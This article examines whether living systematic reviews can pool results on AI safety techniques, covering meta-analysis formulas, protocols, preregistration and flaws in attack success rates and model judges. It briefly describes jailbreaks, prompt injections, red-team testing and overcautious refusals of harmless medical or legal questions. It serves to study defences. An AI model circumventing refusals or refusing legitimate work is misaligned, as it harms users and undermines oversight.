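# Living systematic reviews of AI safety techniques: can results pooled across labs be trusted?

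## What is a living systematic review, and what would one of AI safety techniques look like?

A living systematic review is a summary of research that its authors keep up to date by frequently searching for new studies and adding them. As in any systematic review, they gather every study of one question, using a method they wrote down beforehand. They judge how much to trust each study and, where the studies are alike enough, combine the numerical results into one average, which is called pooling or meta-analysis. The method was developed in medicine. Many labs have now produced results on AI safety techniques, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests or filtering its outputs. It is an open question whether an average of those results would deserve any trust, because the studies measure harm in different ways, can share test prompts and models, and each published result may be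 the best of many runs, with the rest left unpublished.

### Cochrane and the steps of a review

The best-known producer of systematic reviews is Cochrane, an independent non-profit founded in 1993. Its handbook explains how to review the effects of "interventions", which in medicine include drugs, operations and advice. In a review of AI safety, the intervention would be a safety technique.

Reviewers begin with a question narrow enough to answer. In medicine, the question specifies a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. For AI, the matching parts might be chat models, refusal training, the same models without that training, and the share of harmful requests they comply with. The reviewers then write a protocol, a dated public document that fixes the question, the rules for which studies count and the planned analyses before anyone examines results. Next they search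 databases and screen what they find, usually on titles and abstracts first and then on full text. Screening quickly reduces the number of studies. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of attacks on language-model systems and defences against them, started with 2,217 references, removed 214 duplicates, cut the rest to 436 on titles and abstracts and to 156 on full text, and then added 42 found through citations.

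Reviewers extract the same items from each included study into a table showing who tested what, on how many cases, and with what result. They also appraise each study's risk of bias, meaning how likely its design, conduct or reporting is to have pushed the result in one direction. They synthesise the results only after these steps, as an average or as a structured account in words. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), the handbook's chapter on averaging, opens with a section headed "Do not start here!" and warns that a pooled result can badly mislead when reviewers have neglected the earlier steps.

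The last step is to update the review. Cumpston and Flemyng (2024), in *Updating a review*, cite a study of 100 systematic reviews that found a median of 5.5 years before a review needed updating, though 7% were already out of date when published. A living review adds new evidence sooner, for example by searching every month and updating the published version soon after. This takes a lot of work, so Cumpston and Flemyng recommend it mainly for questions that are very important to decision makers, where new studies arrive often and are likely to change the findings.

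AI safety looks like a natural candidate for a living systematic review. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 AI safety papers, but its search closed on 1 November 2023, fifteen months before the paper's February 2025 version. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concede that a one-off review captures the field only as it was when the search was done.

### How researchers test a safety technique

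A safety technique is a change to a model, or to the system around it, meant to make harmful behaviour rarer. *A Systematic Literature Review on LLM Defenses Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreaking* (Correia, Achjian and colleagues, 2026) sorts one large group of techniques by the stage at which developers apply them. These techniques defend large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots, against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals, and prompt injections, which are pieces of text that hijack its instructions. During training, developers may train a model further on harmful requests paired with refusals, or try to make it unlearn dangerous knowledge. Other techniques leave the model unchanged and work at deployment. Developers may filter requests or answers, add a reminder of the rules before and after the user's message, or have a second model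 paraphrase the message first, since many attacks depend on exact wording.

The usual test resembles a small trial. Researchers run a benchmark, here a fixed set of prompts that ask for something harmful, through a model with and without the technique. A judge, often another language model, decides which answers are harmful. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), the judge gave each answer one of three labels: refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The rate of harmful compliance is the share of answers labelled unsafe compliance. Studies of jailbreaks generally report the attack success rate, which *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) defines as the share of malicious goals in the dataset for which the judge scored the attempt a success.

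*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports 300 attempts for each pairing of safeguard and attack. Against an undefended model, the attack labelled "fluent" succeeded 74% of the time, with a 95% interval of 69% to 79%. A guard model, which blocks suspicious prompts before they get an answer, cut this to 3%. With five of the six other safeguards, the success rate stayed within the undefended interval, so the test showed no clear effect for them. The judge refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses, mostly ones where the attack had worked. Counting those refusals as safe answers would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points per safeguard.

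Correia and colleagues note that overly strict safety training makes a model refuse harmless questions too, so some studies also report how well the model still does its ordinary work. A review that pooled only the harm rates would not show whether a technique that reduced harm had also made the model less useful.

### The arithmetic of pooling

Reviewers first put every result on a common scale, the effect size. For a yes-or-no outcome such as harmful compliance, they often use the odds ratio. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), so a model that complies with 40% of harmful requests has odds of 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67. The odds ratio is the odds with the technique divided by the odds without it. Statisticians work with its natural logarithm, which puts halving and doubling the odds at equal distances from zero in opposite directions. A negative log odds ratio means the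 odds of harmful compliance are lower with the technique.

Suppose a lab runs 220 harmful prompts on a model with and without a safety technique. The plain model complies with 88 (40%), and the model with the technique complies with 75 (34%). The odds ratio is (75/145)/(88/132), about 0.78, and its logarithm is −0.25. The standard error, which measures how far chance might move the estimate, is √(1/88 + 1/132 + 1/75 + 1/145), or 0.20, if the two sets of answers count as independent samples. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from −0.64 to 0.14. It includes zero, so this result on its own is compatible with the technique having no effect.

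Deeks and colleagues report that in medicine, relative measures such as odds ratios tend to be more consistent across studies than differences between rates. They also call the odds ratio the hardest measure to understand. The example illustrates this difficulty, since the odds of a harmful answer fell by 22% but the number of harmful answers fell by only 15%.

The standard way to combine such results is the inverse-variance average:

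M = Σ(Yᵢ × Wᵢ) / ΣWᵢ, with Wᵢ = 1/SEᵢ²

SE(M) = 1/√(ΣWᵢ)

Here Yᵢ is the effect size from study i, SEᵢ is its standard error, Wᵢ is its weight, Σ means a sum over all the studies, M is the pooled estimate and SE(M) is its standard error. More precise studies get more weight. Cochrane's *Introduction to meta-analysis*, a set of teaching slides, gives an example with made-up trials of coffee and headaches, in which a trial with 132 people gets 26.4% of the weight and one with 32 people gets 2.9%.

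This version is the fixed-effect model. Its standard error normally rests on the assumption that the true effect is the same in every study, so that the results differ only by chance. The random-effects model drops that assumption and supposes instead that the true effects themselves vary, usually along a normal curve. The formulas for M and SE(M) stay the same, but the weights become:

Wᵢ = 1/(SEᵢ² + τ²)

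The new symbol τ² (tau squared) is the variance of the true effects between studies, and its square root τ is their standard deviation. Statisticians call this variation heterogeneity. They estimate τ² from how much more the results scatter than their standard errors would predict. The two models give the same answer when τ² is zero. When it is large, the interval around the average widens. The weights also become more equal, because a very precise study of one setting provides little information about the others.

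### An illustrative review

To illustrate the consequences with invented numbers, suppose a review of one safety technique has found twelve reports from four labs. Each report gives a log odds ratio for harmful compliance, with a standard error of 0.20, about what the 220-prompt test above would produce. The twelve estimates average −0.25, which means the odds of harmful compliance are about 22% lower with the technique than without it.

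Each report has a weight of 1/0.20², or 25, so the twelve weights add up to 300. The pooled standard error is therefore 1/√300, or 0.058, and the 95% interval runs from −0.36 to −0.14, which corresponds to a 13% to 30% reduction in the odds. The interval from a single report with the average result would include zero, but the pooled interval is well below it. Pooling is appealing because it adds this precision, which a developer choosing a safeguard would welcome.

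The interval is reliable only if four assumptions hold. The first is that all twelve reports estimate the same quantity, and they may well not. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* describes one version of the attack success rate that averages over repeated attempts at each goal and another that counts a goal as lost if any attempt succeeds. The second version always gives a rate at least as high as the first. A random-effects model allows true effects to differ in size, but it makes the pooled estimate less precise and cannot correct for reports that measure different outcomes. If τ were 0.20 in the illustrative review, each weight would fall from 25 to 12.5, the pooled standard error would rise to 0.082, and the interval would stretch from −0.41 to −0.09. That interval is only for the average effect. The true effects in individual settings would mostly lie between −0.64 and 0.14, and in about one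 setting in ten the technique would make harmful compliance more likely.

The reports also have to be free of bias, because averaging reduces chance error but not errors that all the studies share. If weak test methods in every report make the technique look 0.10 better than it is, the average will be wrong by 0.10, no matter how many reports are pooled.

The standard error drops from 0.20 to 0.058 only if the chance errors of the twelve reports are independent, so that they partly cancel. Four labs that test on the same prompts, start from the same base model or rely on the same judge will tend to err in the same direction. Their errors then cancel less, and the true standard error is larger than 0.058.

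Finally, no relevant results can be left out. If a lab tries a technique twenty times and publishes only the best run, that result is real but overstates the technique's usual effect. Neither formula accounts for unpublished runs.

### What exists so far

Several teams have carried out the early steps of such a review but stopped before averaging results. Moia and colleagues followed PRISMA, a widely used set of rules for reporting how reviewers searched for, screened and selected studies, and mapped defences to attacks and to stages of development. Correia and colleagues instead used guidelines by the software engineer Barbara Kitchenham, as did Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, who sorted their papers by type of risk and type of method. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026) comes closer to grading evidence, since it records whether each countermeasure has only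 been proposed, has been designed or built, or has been evaluated.

The review by Correia and colleagues comes closest to providing the data a meta-analysis needs. For each of 88 studies, its tables list how well the defence performed, on which models and against which attacks. One entry is Jatmo, which fine-tunes a model for a single task so that it never learns to follow arbitrary instructions. Jatmo cut the success rate of prompt injections from as much as 87% to almost nothing, but it is unsuitable for a general-purpose chatbot, so its figure could hardly be averaged with those for chatbot filters. Correia and colleagues make comparability one of their four research questions and present the results as a catalogue. Another PRISMA-based review, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), explicitly rules out a pooled estimate.

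Some catalogues are living or nearly so. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2025) plan to continuously update *SafetyPrompts*, their list of open datasets for testing and improving model safety, but it does not cover the effects of techniques. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in a yearly series, organises some 800 links, and its compilers say they spent only about two hours on each entry.

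No living review seems to pool the effects of AI safety techniques. Searches of arXiv, PubMed and the wider web in December 2026 found none. The most similar project, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), reviews experiments on people working with generative AI. Its AI agents search for experiments, screen them, extract their data and pool the results under a protocol that the three researchers registered in advance. The October 2026 run screened 15,495 records and pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, however, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

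So whether the average was positive or negative depended on the comparison chosen. A review of safety techniques would also have to choose a comparison, such as an undefended model or one that already has a filter. The results also varied widely, and Vaccaro and colleagues attribute about 93% of the variation to real differences between experiments rather than to chance. They checked the agents' work only lightly, auditing 30 papers themselves at each stage. They also excluded preprints and technical reports, which would badly weaken a safety review because much of the work by AI companies is published only in those forms.

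*Towards evidence gap maps for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more modest proposal. An evidence gap map is a grid that shows which interventions researchers have studied against which outcomes, with empty cells where studies are missing. One reader who knew such maps from other fields welcomed the idea but replied that they work best once a field is settled enough to agree on its outcomes. The reader was unsure what the outcome would be for AI safety.

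## What has to be decided before anyone looks at the results?

Reviewers who already know which studies favour a technique can unintentionally write rules that favour it too. Suppose the twelve estimates in the illustrative review differ only by chance, and the reviewers, after reading them all, make the reasonable-sounding decision to exclude reports that used an older benchmark. If this rule happens to remove the three least favourable reports, the average log odds ratio will typically move from −0.25 to about −0.33, and the apparent fall in the odds of harmful compliance will grow from 22% to 28%. A reader of the finished review could not tell that the reviewers chose the rule after seeing the results.

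A protocol guards against this by putting the rules on record first. Cochrane's *Planning the review methods at protocol stage* requires the plan to specify the search, the methods for rating risk of bias and combining results, the subgroups to compare, and how reviewers will judge and summarise the certainty of the evidence. Reviewers may still change the plan when something unexpected comes up, but Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024), in *Starting a review*, ask them to declare every change and never to base one on how it affects the result.

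### How known results can bias a review

*Prospective, collaborative approaches to meta-analysis* (Seidler, Godolphin and colleagues, 2026) lists the choices that knowing the results can bias. The table below summarises the list and adds an invented example of each for a safety technique.

| Choice | How known results can bias it | Example for a safety technique |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of the review | Striking results may come out first, so a review timed to them misses the rest | Reviewers begin the month a lab announces a large success |
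| Question and eligible studies | Narrow criteria can shut out studies that conflict with the reviewers' beliefs | They count only tests against the attack the technique handles best |
| Eligible participants | Reviewers can limit the review to a group that seemed to benefit | They drop small models after seeing that these gained little |
| Main outcome | Reviewers can favour the outcome on which a benefit appeared | They keep harmful compliance and drop refusals of harmless requests |
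| Risk-of-bias ratings | An unexpected result can make a study look badly run | They mark down the one report that found no effect |
| Analysis | Reviewers can pick the model, subgroups or exclusions that suit them | They remove an extreme result for no other reason than its size |

The choice between a fixed-effect and a random-effects model can change a review's answer. Suppose a large report has a standard error of 0.20 and a small one has a standard error of 0.60. Under the fixed-effect model, the large report gets nine times the weight of the small one. Under a random-effects model with τ = 0.40, it gets only 2.6 times the weight. If the small report shows a larger effect, the random-effects average will therefore be larger than the fixed-effect average. Seidler and colleagues say there are often good reasons to choose the random-effects model, so reviewers should state theirs before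 they know which model gives the technique a better result.

Lasserson and colleagues accept that reviewers often cannot avoid knowing some of the evidence before they write the protocol, because most reviews look back at finished studies. Partly for that reason, they want the team to include people who are not experts in the subject, such as specialists in review methods. In an AI safety review, for example, a statistician who has not followed the jailbreak literature could draft the eligibility rules.

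### Turning medicine's question into one about models

When medicine's four-part review question is applied to AI safety, the population is a model family and version, the intervention is a technique, the comparator is a baseline model, and the outcome is a measure of harm. Each is harder to define than its medical counterpart.

The population is hard to define because models change. Companies offer them through an API, an interface that lets other programs send requests, and a general name such as "gpt-5" can refer to a different version from one month to the next. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that serve their own models this way. All nine offered names tied to a date or version, but only two published a central list of which version each general name currently referred to. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was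 the one in the company's safety evaluation. The name "deepseek-chat" has been in continuous use since May 2024, but the model behind it has gone through several versions.

Such changes can overturn a finding. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name, and that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks over more than four months on 189 API endpoints, each a model served by a particular provider. The checks detected 37 suspected changes, all but three in open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download them.

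Researchers can catch some model changes. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) used software that compared the model name returned with each answer against the registered name and stopped if they differed. That check would miss a change to the model if its name stayed the same.

The intervention is difficult to isolate because developers seldom deploy one technique alone. Abraham and Bucknall distinguish changes to the model's weights from changes to the system around it, such as its standing instructions, its safety classifiers and the routing of requests between models. If a release combines several of these and the rate of harmful compliance falls, reviewers cannot tell which one worked. McKenzie, Brennan and colleagues (2024), in *Defining the criteria for including studies and how they will be grouped*, discuss the same problem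 in programmes that combine dietary advice, training and support groups. They expect the most useful options to be estimating each component's contribution statistically or classing a bundle by its main component, though both are hard to carry out. Reviewers can also group all bundles together, report them separately or exclude them. Twelve reports would probably be too few to separate the effects of many components.

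The comparator is a separate difficulty because nearly every public chat model has already had safety training. A model "without the technique" therefore usually has some protection, and the amount varies. In the 220-prompt test described earlier, the technique cut harmful compliance from 40% to 34%. If both versions had run behind a filter that caught nine in ten harmful answers, the rates would have been 4% and 3.4%. The technique would still have prevented 15% of the harmful answers that got past the filter, but the log odds ratio would have shrunk from −0.25 to −0.17. With so few harmful answers, the standard error would have grown from 0.20 to 0.51. An inverse-variance average would give the filtered test less than a sixth of the weight of the unfiltered one, even if the filtered test was closer to how companies deploy models.

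If the outcome is "attack success rate", the protocol also has to state how many attempts an attacker gets at each request and who or what judges the answers, because changing either can change the rate. Medicine has a similar problem. McKenzie and colleagues cite a review of 563 studies of dementia and mild cognitive impairment that found 321 different methods of measuring cognition.

They also say the main outcomes should normally cover at least one possible benefit and one possible harm. For refusal training, the obvious harm is refusing harmless requests. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) reports this harm for a range of defences, along with lost performance and extra computation. It also warns that blanket refusals of legitimate medical, legal or mental-health questions can do the most harm to non-experts who have nowhere else to ask.

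### A protocol for the illustrative review

The protocol below is for an example review of additional refusal training. Its thresholds are judgement calls, and other reviewers could reasonably choose different ones, as long as they did so before seeing the results.

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Question | Does additional refusal training make chat models less likely to comply with harmful requests? |
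| Models | Chat models with a dated version name or, if open-weight, an exact set of weights. Reviewers list reports on other models but leave them out of the average. |
| Technique | Further training on harmful requests paired with refusals. If the lab changed another safeguard at the same time, the report counts as a bundle and stays out of the average. |
| Baseline | The same model before the additional training, with all other safeguards unchanged. |
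| Primary outcome | Log odds ratio for harmful compliance, with one attempt per request and a named version of the judge. |
| Cost measure | Log odds ratio for refusing harmless requests. Reviewers ask the lab for missing figures and show this result beside the primary outcome. |
| Sources | Journals, conferences, preprints, system cards, company reports and blog posts, and unpublished results that labs supply, in any language. |
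| Several reports from one lab | One result per model. Where reports overlap, reviewers take the test the lab named in advance as its main one, then the test with the most prompts, then the earliest. Results for different models all count, but the analysis allows for correlation between them. |
| Risk of bias | Two reviewers rate each report independently, from its methods alone, before they see its results. |
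| Conditions for pooling | At least five eligible results from at least three labs, all with an output filter or all without one, and judges that agree with human labels on at least 90% of a sample of answers. Otherwise reviewers present the results one by one. |
| Analysis | A random-effects average, with the range in which most true effects probably lie. One subgroup comparison: tests by the developer against tests by outsiders. |
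| Changes | Public, dated and explained, with a note of whether the reviewers already knew the results. |

The list of sources includes system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model and its safety tests, even though companies choose what goes into them and may give a flattering picture. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the unpublished studies reviewers find may be unrepresentative, but they think excluding all unpublished work would create a worse bias.

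A lab may describe the same test in a paper, a blog post and a system card, and counting all three would treat one experiment as three. Reviewers therefore need a rule for choosing among the reports. McKenzie and colleagues recommend a fixed order of preference that does not depend on the result. Their example is a review of feedback to healthcare providers, which took each study's primary outcome if it had one, otherwise the outcome used in its sample-size calculation, and otherwise the outcome with the median effect.

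Strict rules make the pooled estimate less precise. If they left only seven of the twelve reports, the pooled standard error under the fixed-effect model would rise from 0.058 to 0.076. With the average still at −0.25, the 95% interval would run from −0.40 to −0.10 instead of −0.36 to −0.14. Reviewers may then be tempted to relax the rules until enough reports qualify. McKenzie and colleagues suggest naming a broader group in advance, to use if the narrow one is too small. Here the broader group might be all training methods that teach a model to refuse.

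### What reviews of AI do at present

Reviews that follow the same reporting guidance still handle their protocols differently. For *LLM Harms*, Chen, Atkinson and colleagues (2025) registered their protocol on the Open Science Framework, a public site for research plans and data, before carrying out the review. The registration has a permanent identifier, and any later change is dated. For *LAAF*, a review of who is accountable when language models cause harm, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) fixed their protocol before running any search but did not register it, which they list as a limitation. *EvalSafetyGap* offers its protocol on request.

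Public registration lets readers compare the plan with the finished review, so they don't have to take the reviewers' word for what came first. But registration does not make the plan a good one. Chen and colleagues stopped going through a database's search results after two successive pages with no new, obviously relevant titles, a rule that could miss studies further down. Chaturvedi and colleagues limited their main search to peer-reviewed work, which would exclude most system cards from a review of safety techniques.

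### Why registration proves less for AI experiments

Registration is persuasive in a drug trial because the researchers have yet to recruit patients and collect data. It is less persuasive for a review of published safety results, because the reviewers may have read every report before they wrote the protocol. The same is often true of the individual studies, because a lab can run a benchmark privately in minutes, see which settings work, and then register those settings as its plan.

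Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much a result can depend on the researcher's choices. She simulated a test of anchoring under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and data-handling rule. Anchoring is the tendency of a number mentioned beforehand to pull later estimates towards it. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, none at all or the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as evidence that the finding was robust.

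The economist John Horton and colleagues have argued that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that preregistration is more necessary when experiments are cheap, because expense no longer limits how many versions a researcher can try. She points out that the same objection applies to meta-analysis, where anyone can reanalyse published results at almost no cost, yet registers of planned reviews such as PROSPERO now have wide support. That is a good reason to commit to a plan, but readers would still need a way to check that the researchers had not already seen the results.

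Vaccaro's template is meant to narrow this gap. Researchers must disclose how many prompts they tried during development and which models they tested, and attest that they have not begun collecting data for the main study. She concedes that researchers can lie, though a written record makes them more likely to be caught. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of how language models check code for security flaws, separated the data used for development from the data used for testing. This protects against accidental overfitting, but outsiders still have to trust that nobody looked at the test data early.

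### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to prevent p-hacking, which means trying one analysis after another until the desired result appears. Researchers develop their method on current models, then register it together with a rule for which future models qualify. They run the main analysis on the first qualifying model released after that. This is meant to restore the separation between planning an analysis and seeing its data. The rule has to be precise enough for someone outside the project to decide whether a new model qualifies.

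To test the idea, Thomas and colleagues chose two tasks in which any positive finding would be false. In the first, models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as human-written or AI-generated, and presumably none were AI-generated. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories, which was the second day in about half the pairs. The researchers tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

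Most hacks failed on the next model, 17 of 23 (74%) in the peer-review task and 32 of 44 (73%) in the food-diary task. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice by registering the plan on 25 March 2026, six days before the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven configurations that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20. Even if a researcher chose configurations strategically, at least 60% of hacks failed. When Thomas and colleagues planted real effects in the food-diary data, the next model detected them about as often as a repeat test on the same model did.

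The food-diary result is weaker than it appears because the threshold for counting a result as a hack was low. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives 53 or more heads in about 31% of trials, which is close to the 27% of cases in which hacks carried over. Thomas and colleagues calculate that conventional statistical significance would have required 59%, and only two of the results in that task reached it. So the experiment mainly shows that small, partly accidental shifts tend to disappear in a fresh test, and it provides little evidence about large distortions that a researcher deliberately builds into a prompt. Thomas and colleagues also caution that they studied only two yes-or-no tasks with 100 items each.

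They answer two objections. The first is that a researcher could secretly register many plans and report only the one that worked, but some registries block near-duplicates or eventually make every plan public. The second is that waiting for a newer model is enough without registering a plan. But a researcher who hasn't committed to a plan could search for a new hack on that model, and four of the six models released after the registration had at least one. For a plan registered on a random day in the period they studied, the median wait for the next qualifying release was about ten days.

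A further problem in applying the method to safety techniques is that Thomas and colleagues assume nobody can run the next model before its release. Its developer can, often for months, so a company proves very little by registering a test of its own unreleased model. The commitment would mean more if the qualifying model had to come from a different company. This requirement would work better for filters and prompts, which outsiders can add to a commercial model, than for refusal training, which usually requires access to the model's weights. A technique might also do worse on the next model for a legitimate reason, for example because better safety training has left fewer harmful answers to prevent.

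A living review can use the same idea without asking any lab to change how it works. The reviewers could have known the results behind the first average, but later updates will include tests of models released after the reviewers registered the protocol. If they report those tests separately, readers can see whether the effect holds in data that could not have shaped the review's rules.

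## Do the numbers that labs report measure the same thing?

The example protocol accepts only tests that allow one attempt per request, but labs did not design their published tests to fit it. Those tests may allow different numbers of attempts and use different judges and definitions of harm. If reviewers average the attack success rates from such tests, the pooled figure may not describe the result of any useful test.

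### When two rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and their Microsoft colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions about attack success rates rest on comparisons of unlike things. They illustrate the problem with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. These figures describe only the patients in the trial. To conclude that the new treatment is better in general, researchers have to use them to estimate the probability that any such patient would survive three years on each treatment, which cannot be observed directly. Statisticians call the exact quantity a study is designed to estimate its estimand.

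If a trial compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on an old one, the new treatment would have an unfair advantage, because a group's survival rate can only fall with time. Enrolling more patients would not remove that advantage.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the estimands (the quantities the reported rates are meant to measure) are worth comparing. The second is that each reported rate is a valid measurement of its estimand. Defining the estimand for a jailbreak test means stating what counts as a harmful answer, which population of harmful requests the prompts represent, and what conditions the attacker works under.

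A review of safety techniques partly avoids this problem because it compares a model with and without the technique inside the same report. Both measurements normally use the same prompts, judge and number of attempts, so the two rates measure the same quantity. But the size of the fall from one rate to the other also depends on those choices, so falls from different reports could measure different things even if each report is sound.

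Labs can report different quantities under the name "attack success rate". Suppose a lab tries two attack prompts on 100 harmful requests. Prompt A succeeds on 30 requests and prompt B on 20, including 10 on which A also succeeds. The lab could report 25% (the average of the two), 30% (the better prompt) or 40% (the requests on which at least one prompt succeeded). Even the narrower label "Top-1" is ambiguous. Chouldechova and colleagues found one well-known paper that uses it for the success rate of the best prompt and another that uses it for the share of requests on which at least one prompt succeeded.

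It can also be unclear which requests a reported number covers. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's performance on the questions in a benchmark from its performance on all similar questions. The difference between two models can be statistically significant on the first measure but not on the second, because the second measure's margin of error must also account for which questions were included in the benchmark.

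Treating repeated answers to the same prompt as independent affects the weights in a meta-analysis. If a lab runs the same 220 prompts 50 times each and counts the 11,000 answers as independent, its standard error falls from 0.20 to about 0.03. A fixed-effect average would then give its result 50 times the weight of one from a lab that ran each prompt once, although the extra runs provide far less than 50 times as much information about requests outside the set.

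### How many attempts the rate allows

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed on a later try. If each attempt has the same independent probability p of success, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Suppose a technique halves p from 1% to 0.5%. The result depends heavily on how many attempts the study allows:

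| Attempts per request | Success rate without the technique | Success rate with it | Relative fall | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 50% | −0.70 |
| 100 | 63% | 39% | 38% | −0.98 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 99.3% | 0.7% | −5.04 |

The technique does the same thing in all three studies, but as the number of attempts grows, it looks worse when measured by the relative fall and better when measured by the log odds ratio. Converting every result to log odds therefore does not make the studies comparable.

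The number of attempts also changes how much weight each study gets. With 220 prompts, the one-attempt study would probably have only two or three successes without the technique and about one with it, so the standard error of its log odds ratio would be about 1.2, compared with about 0.20 for the hundred-attempt study. An inverse-variance average would give the hundred-attempt study more than 30 times the weight, so the pooled result would almost entirely reflect the technique's effect over a hundred attempts.

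Published comparisons have mixed the two kinds of rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a paper that reported 89% success for one attack method and 31% for another on the same model. For the first method, the researchers generated 392 answers to each request and used a scoring model to pick the one to judge. For the second, they judged a single answer. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time, so the gap does not show that the first method is better.

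It may seem that reviewers could convert every rate to a single attempt by turning the formula round:

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/K)

An average one-attempt success rate can be converted to a 49-attempt rate this way only if every request has the same chance of success. Suppose the average one-attempt rate is 20%. If each request succeeds 20% of the time, nearly all of them will succeed at least once in 49 attempts. If instead a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, the rate after 49 attempts is still 20%. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a report gives only the average.

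Chouldechova and colleagues found this pattern in practice. They sent 100 requests to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 sampling settings, which control how the model picks its words, and collected 49 answers to each request under each setting. The one-attempt success rate stayed near 20% under most settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once varied much more. Some settings spread the chance of success over more requests without changing the average. A safety technique could have a similar effect, for example by making a few requests much safer and many others slightly riskier. It might then look useless in a one-attempt study and harmful in a hundred-attempt study.

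### What the judge gets wrong

Two labs may estimate the same quantity and still report different numbers because their judges make different mistakes. Let a be the true share of harmful answers. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. Out of all answers, the judge correctly flags TPR × a and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − a), so on average:

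reported rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both produce harmful answers half the time. The judge is right about 80% of the answers from each system, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. For the first system, it labels 76% of harmful answers and 16% of harmless ones as harmful, so the expected reported rate is 0.38 + 0.08, or 0.46. For the second, it labels 90% and 30% as harmful, so the expected rate is 0.45 + 0.15, or 0.60. A reader would conclude that the first system is safer, although the difference comes only from the judge's mistakes.

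Even a judge with the same error rates on every model can distort a technique's effect. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones, and a technique cuts the true rate of harmful answers from 20% to 10%. The reported rate falls from 26% (0.18 + 0.08) to 18% (0.09 + 0.09). This is a drop of 31% instead of 50%, and the log odds ratio is −0.47 instead of −0.81.

The distortion gets worse as harmful answers become rarer, because a larger share of the flagged answers are false alarms. If the technique cuts the true rate from 2% to 1%, the rate measured with the same judge falls from 11.6% to 10.8%, a reduction of only 7%. Two labs could therefore use the same judge to test a technique that halves the true rate in both labs, yet report reductions of 31% and 7% because one lab started with a safer model. In a random-effects model, that gap would count as real variation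 in how well the technique works.

In the illustrative review, a typical report shows harmful compliance falling from 40% to 34%. If this judge produced those figures, the true fall would be from 37.5% to 30%, and the log odds ratio would be −0.34 instead of −0.25. Pooling would not remove this error if all twelve reports used such a judge.

This judge is right about 90% of answers, so it would meet the example protocol's requirement of 90% agreement with human labels. Overall agreement is a poor test, because if one answer in ten is harmful, a judge that labels every answer safe also scores 90%. The protocol would be better if it set separate limits for the TPR and FPR and required labs to check both on answers from each version of the model.

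The judge needs to be checked on both versions of the model because a technique can change the style of the model's answers, which can change how often the judge makes mistakes. Suppose refusal training leaves the true rate of harmful answers at 20% but replaces blunt refusals with longer, more helpful ones. If this raises the judge's false positive rate from 0.10 to 0.15, the reported rate of harmful answers rises from 26% to 30%, and the training appears to have made the model less safe.

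OpenAI found errors of this kind when it and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. On one jailbreak test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. After staff read many of the apparent failures, OpenAI (2025) concluded that mistakes by the automated grader caused most of the gap. The grader tended to make mistakes when a model declined or redirected a request in a nuanced way, and it made them more often with the two Claude models. The conclusion is more credible because it removed most of the apparent advantage of OpenAI's own models.

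The errors can be large in difficult cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited four judges against 6,642 human labels. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time, one widely used judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. The audit covered only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so it excluded the obvious refusals that judges normally get right. Its figures are therefore too pessimistic for ordinary test results, but they show that a judge's accuracy on one model may not carry over to another.

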